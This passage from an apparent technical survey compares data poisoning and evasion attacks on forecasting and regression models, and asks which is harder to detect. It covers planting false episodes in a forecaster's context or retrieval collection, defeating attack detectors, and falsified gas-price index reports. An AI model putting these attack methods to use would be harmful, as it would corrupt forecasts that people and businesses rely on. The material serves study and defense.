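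Histories can also contain accidental errors. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), the Chronos-Bolt model's forecasts got steadily worse as outliers in the history grew larger. *TS-Fault* (2026) compared 21 forecasters on data with simulated faults. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the best on clean data but had the three highest average errors on faulty data.

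A forecasting equivalent of Alparslan's attack would copy the latest readings into an earlier part of the history and follow them with a false outcome. A model that looks for similar episodes in the past might then repeat that outcome. The attack would not require a backdoor in the pretrained model, because the false example would be in the input. Neither Zhang, Zhang and colleagues nor the studies of outliers and faults tested such an attack, so it is unclear whether one planted episode could redirect a forecast.

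The attacker might not need access to the series being forecast. *Chronos-2* (2025) describes a forecaster that can use related series as context, so a false history for one shop could affect the forecast for another. Other systems add examples from an outside collection, which *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) calls retrieval augmentation. If such a system picks the past episodes most similar to the current one, an attacker who can write to the collection could add a near-copy of the current readings with a false continuation, which the system would probably select.

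## Whether poisoning is harder to detect than evasion

Detecting an attack can mean recognizing the altered data, recognizing the damaged model, or tracing the cause afterward. The common claim that poisoning is harder to detect than evasion does not distinguish among these.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), doesn't clearly support or contradict the claim that poisoning is harder to detect than evasion. Availability poisoning usually shows up in standard performance metrics, but targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. Detecting evasion is about as hard as building a model that withstands it.

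### Recognizing altered data

The best argument that poisoning is harder to detect than evasion is that the defender may have no clean reference. An evasion attacker leaves the trained model unchanged, so a defender can compare an input with that model's predictions. To check training data, a defender usually has to fit a model to it first, and the poisoned rows pull that fit toward themselves, sometimes so far that a clean row looks the most suspicious. A poisoning attacker can also spread the harm over many rows that each look ordinary.

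But spreading the harm leaves more evidence in total. Suppose an attacker wants to shift a forecast by $0.2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. An evasion attacker facing a fixed autoregressive model of order 1 with a coefficient of 0.5 has to change the latest reading by $0.4\sigma$, and no test of that one reading could reliably tell the change from noise. A poisoning attacker could get the same shift by raising 20% of the training responses by $\sigma$ each. A defender who knows which supplier each row came from could find these rows from their average, as with the compromised meters in the earlier example, but might never find them without that information.

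The defender also has more time to detect poisoning than evasion. They can examine a training table offline, try several methods on it and pay someone to check a few rows against a trusted source. At test time, an operator forecasting the next hour's electricity demand has to accept or reject the latest readings immediately.

This kind of inspection usually catches crude poison. In their original tests, TRIM and iTrim removed most of the extreme rows, but later attackers got past TRIM by accepting less damage in exchange for being harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for backdoors, where filtering the training data works better if the attacker controls a large share of it.

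### Why detectors of evasion fail

Test-time evasion can be hard to detect, even though the defender only has to notice that an input was altered, not predict correctly from it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detectors they tested for image classifiers. They considered three attackers: one unaware of the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but not its parameters.

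Six of the detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and the other two helped only on simple datasets.

Testing a detector against an attacker who doesn't know about it can be misleading. Two detectors for handwritten digits each caught at least 98% of such an attacker's images. Carlini and Wagner then searched for images that would fool both the classifier and the detector, and succeeded every time. The average change to an image (measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes) rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. On small color photographs, the same detectors could catch 70% of attacks only by also rejecting 40% of unaltered images.

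Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Suppose a detector works against any change of size up to $\varepsilon$. That is, it accepts the honest input and classifies it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version. A defender could then build a classifier that is correct under any change of size up to $\varepsilon/2$, with no option to reject:

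1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, use its answer.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within $\varepsilon/2$ for an input that it accepts, and use the answer for that one.

The search always finds an input, because the honest input is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the altered one. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the honest input, and every answer the detector accepts within that distance is correct.

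The search would take far too long for this classifier to be usable, but the construction is useful for checking published results. A claim that a detector has 90% accuracy against changes of 8/255 of the brightness range implies that a classifier can have 90% accuracy against changes of 4/255. The best known classifier had about 79% accuracy on the standard dataset. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best available. Researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

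Slow searches might make classifiers much more robust, which would make the implied results less surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because the evidence suggests that training data is the main limit on robustness, and the construction needs no more data than the detector.

The proof uses only distances, so it carries over to regression if "correct" means within some tolerance of the true number. It also seems to carry over to poisoning, with the whole training table as the input and the number of replaced rows as the distance. A detector that works against any $k$ replaced rows would then give a slow method of learning correctly when $k/2$ rows are replaced. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that either attack is harder to detect than the other.

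Most of the evidence on detectors comes from images, so it may make evasion look harder to detect than it is in a short series of numbers. If every coefficient in a linear model is 0.1, an attacker who wants to raise the prediction by 1 can move each of 784 features, the number of pixels in a small image of a digit, by about 0.013. If the model instead uses five past readings, the attacker has to move each by 2.

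More recent assessments of detectors are no more encouraging. Vassilev and colleagues name three types of defense that have held up against evasion, none of which relies on detecting altered inputs: training on attacked inputs, averaging predictions over random noise, and formally proving that small changes to an input cannot alter a prediction.

### Recognizing a damaged model

Evasion does not change the model, so testing it on clean data does not reveal the attack. The forecaster can only notice that a prediction was wrong. In a time series, the error may be clear as soon as the next value arrives, but a single bad forecast is easy to attribute to chance.

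A defender can test a poisoned model at any time but needs clean data to do so, because held-out rows may be poisoned too. Even clean test data may not reveal an integrity attack, and backdoors are even harder to detect. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

Ordinary change gives poisoning an innocent explanation. In the four-number example, one false value moved an autoregressive coefficient from 0.5 to about 0.548. When a forecaster fits such a model to 100 readings, a coefficient of 0.5 has a standard error of about

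$$\sqrt{\frac{1-0.5^2}{100}} \approx 0.087,$$

so a shift of 0.048 would not stand out. If the real process is also changing, the forecaster expects the coefficient to move.

Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on recent data because sensor signals drift, but retraining can also let an attacker poison the detector. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which someone imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining. The detector learns to treat those signals as normal and later misses the real attack.

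Poisoning can also be harder to detect because a poisoned row may have entered the table years before anyone notices a problem, whereas a false reading in an evasion attack is usually only a few time steps old when the bad forecast appears.

### What the two attacks have in common

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put both attacks into one framework to explain when an attack built on a substitute model also works on the real one. Write $g$ for the gradient of the attacker's objective on the real model and $\hat g$ for the gradient on the substitute. For evasion, the objective is the error on the altered input. For poisoning, it is the retrained model's error on clean data, and the gradient is with respect to the poisoned row. If the attacker makes a small change of size $\varepsilon$ in the direction that looks best on the substitute, the real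 objective rises by about

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|_2}\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2.$$

The right-hand side is the rise the attacker would get with the real model. The ratio of the two is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so an attack transfers well if the gradients point in similar directions. For example, if a linear regression model has coefficients of 2 and −3 and the substitute has 3 and −2, the cosine is 12/13, so an evasion attack built on the substitute shifts the real prediction by 92% of the maximum.

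The formula implies that a tiny change is enough when $\|g\|$ is large, and tiny changes are hard to detect. Demontis and colleagues give this as the reason attacks on large neural networks can be imperceptible, while attacks on simpler models with few features are more obvious. Stronger penalties on the coefficients tend to reduce the gradient for both poisoning and evasion. In tests of evasion on images of the digits 8 and 9, the more heavily penalized version of each type of model had smaller gradients and was less vulnerable.

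Poisoning can also make later evasion easier. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked image classifiers that average their predictions over random noise. For each input, this method gives a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. The attacker slightly changed training images of one class and left their labels correct. These are the results for images of ships, under three methods of training the classifier:

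| Training method | Average certified radius, clean | Average certified radius, poisoned | Certified accuracy, clean | Certified accuracy, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise added to images | 0.52 | 0.06 | 86% | 27% |
| Maximizing the radius directly | 0.59 | 0.38 | 84% | 72% |
| Training on attacked images | 0.50 | 0.27 | 79% | 56% |

The certificates are still valid for the poisoned model, but they cover much smaller changes. The attack is hard to see in the training images because no pixel value changed by more than 3% of its range. The damaged model is much easier to recognize, at least in the first row, since anyone who tested it on a few dozen trusted images of ships would notice that accuracy had collapsed.

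The same combination is possible in linear regression, where the largest shift that evasion can cause is proportional to the size of the coefficients. In an earlier example, one poisoned row raised a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.77, so the same false input would shift the prediction 54% further.

Mehra and colleagues also proved that, for a simple classifier fitted by least squares, moving a share $\alpha$ of a class's training points by a given distance has the same effect as moving all of them by $\alpha$ times that distance. An attacker with enough access can therefore hide the poison by replacing a few conspicuous changes with many small ones, as in regression.

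### Tracing the cause

Once someone knows that a model is wrong, poisoning may be easier to investigate than evasion if the training data still exists. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a bad prediction back to the training rows that caused it. An evasion attack leaves evidence only in the inputs, which the operator may not have kept. The evidence can also be lost when a model reads labeled rows at prediction time, if the attacker deletes the false row after the model has used it.

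After finding a false row, an investigator still needs records from outside the model to establish who falsified it, or whether anyone meant to, such as the original sensor logs or the supplier's own accounts.

### False reports behind gas price indexes

A well-documented case of large-scale data falsification occurred in US natural gas markets in the early 2000s. Energy traders reported their deals to trade publications, which used them to calculate price indexes. Companies used these indexes to settle contracts, so a trader could profit by moving an index. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) names five companies that admitted their employees had reported false data.

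The publishers did have filters. For its daily index, the publisher Platts looked for prices more than two standard deviations from the mean and checked some deals with the counterparties. Traders knew this and kept false prices within the day's trading range and made up the names of counterparties.

One of the five companies, El Paso, compared the deals that three of its trading desks had reported with its own records. The figures cover July 2000 to December 2001:

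| Reported deal | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Price and volume matched a real deal | 16 | 0.7% |
| Real deal found, but price or volume differed | 15 | 0.7% |
| No real deal found, price within the market range | 1,821 | 80.5% |
| No real deal found, price up to 1% outside the range | 199 | 8.8% |
| No real deal found, price 1% to 5% outside | 183 | 8.1% |
| No real deal found, price more than 5% outside | 28 | 1.2% |

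A filter that allowed prices up to 5% outside the range would have caught only 28 of the 2,246 inaccurate reports. Comparing the reports with company records exposed nearly all of the inaccurate ones. This supports the view that poisoned data can look ordinary but is easy to find when there is a trusted reference to check it against.

Checking with counterparties worked only some of the time. An editor asked a trader at Williams, another of the five, to name the counterparties to some suspiciously high deals. The trader invented names, and the companies denied any involvement. But at Dynegy, one employee told others to report matching false trades so that the trades would pass such a check.

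Many of the traders had innocent-sounding explanations. Some said they were correcting for false reports by other companies. At CMS, only 116 of 472 reported trades matched exactly. The company's lawyers attributed the rest to rounding, combining small deals and reporting a general sense of the market. FERC's staff thought the traders were most likely moving the indexes to favor their own positions.

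Detection was slow, even though traders often complained to the publishers that the indexes were wrong. The company AEP found evidence of false reports from 1998 to 2002, but none of the five companies announced its findings until September 2002. Investigators then relied on internal records and recorded phone calls, because the publishers refused to reveal their source data.

According to the summary of FERC's investigation, *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), the staff recommended that the commission stop using the indexes to calculate refunds for electricity customers, rather than clean them. The commission would instead use gas prices at the producing hubs, plus the cost of transport.

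The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) fined many of those involved. By 2004, penalties in natural gas cases totaled about \$250 million, according to the CFTC's *Coral Energy Pays $30 Million to Settle U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2004). By March 2007, the agency had acted against 55 companies and traders for false reporting and other manipulation in energy markets, according to its *Defendants Ordered to Pay $1.6 Million in Government's Attempted Manipulation Case* (2007).

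Checking reports against real deals cannot catch someone who manipulates the deals themselves. FERC found that the company Reliant moved gas prices at the California border by rapidly buying and selling far more than it needed. The trades were real, so accurate reports of them still distorted the indexes. Reliant stood out only because of its trading pattern, with 24 days of heavy buying and selling, while all other traders on the same platform had two such days combined across the western states.

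FERC's staff then used four regression models to estimate what prices would have been without this trading. For December 2000, when the average price was \$25.26 per million British thermal units, the estimates ranged from \$14.70 to \$18.09. A defender trying to restore a manipulated series would face the same uncertainty, even after identifying the manipulator. In a later case, CFTC (2015) found that Total Gas & Power had also tried to move gas indexes through its own trades.

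These are cases of falsified or manipulated statistics, not of poisoned models. The publishers calculated the indexes from reported prices and their own judgment, without training a model. A forecaster who later fitted a model to the indexes would have trained it on false prices, but that is a possible side effect, not a documented attack.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker poisoning a regression or forecasting model in use. The real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software. All three kept learning from new data after release, as many forecasting models do, but none predicts a number.

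Their examples of real evasion also come from classification. The identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it with simple methods such as cropping and blurring.

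Counts of known attacks can't show whether poisoning is harder to detect than evasion, because nobody knows how many attacks of either kind went unnoticed. Vassilev and colleagues note that poisoning is difficult to carry out in practice, so evasion might be more common and have more known cases for that reason.

### The two attacks compared

The claim that poisoning is harder to detect than evasion is most convincing for targeted poisoning, when the attacker can supply many ordinary-looking rows and the defender has no trusted data. It is weak for crude poisoning, which a defender can often find before training, and for models whose users can't check their inputs in time. A backdoor attack combines both columns below.

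| | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Training data, perhaps through a supplier | Inputs to a trained model |
| Timing | Before training, with harm possibly much later | At prediction, with immediate harm |
| Persistence | Until someone retrains the model without the false data | Until the false value leaves the input |
| Reach | From a few chosen inputs to every prediction | Only predictions that use the altered input |
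| Detection | More time and evidence, but often no clean reference | An unaltered model for reference, but little time and few reliable detectors |
| Repair | Remove or correct the false data, then retrain | Correct the input and predict again |
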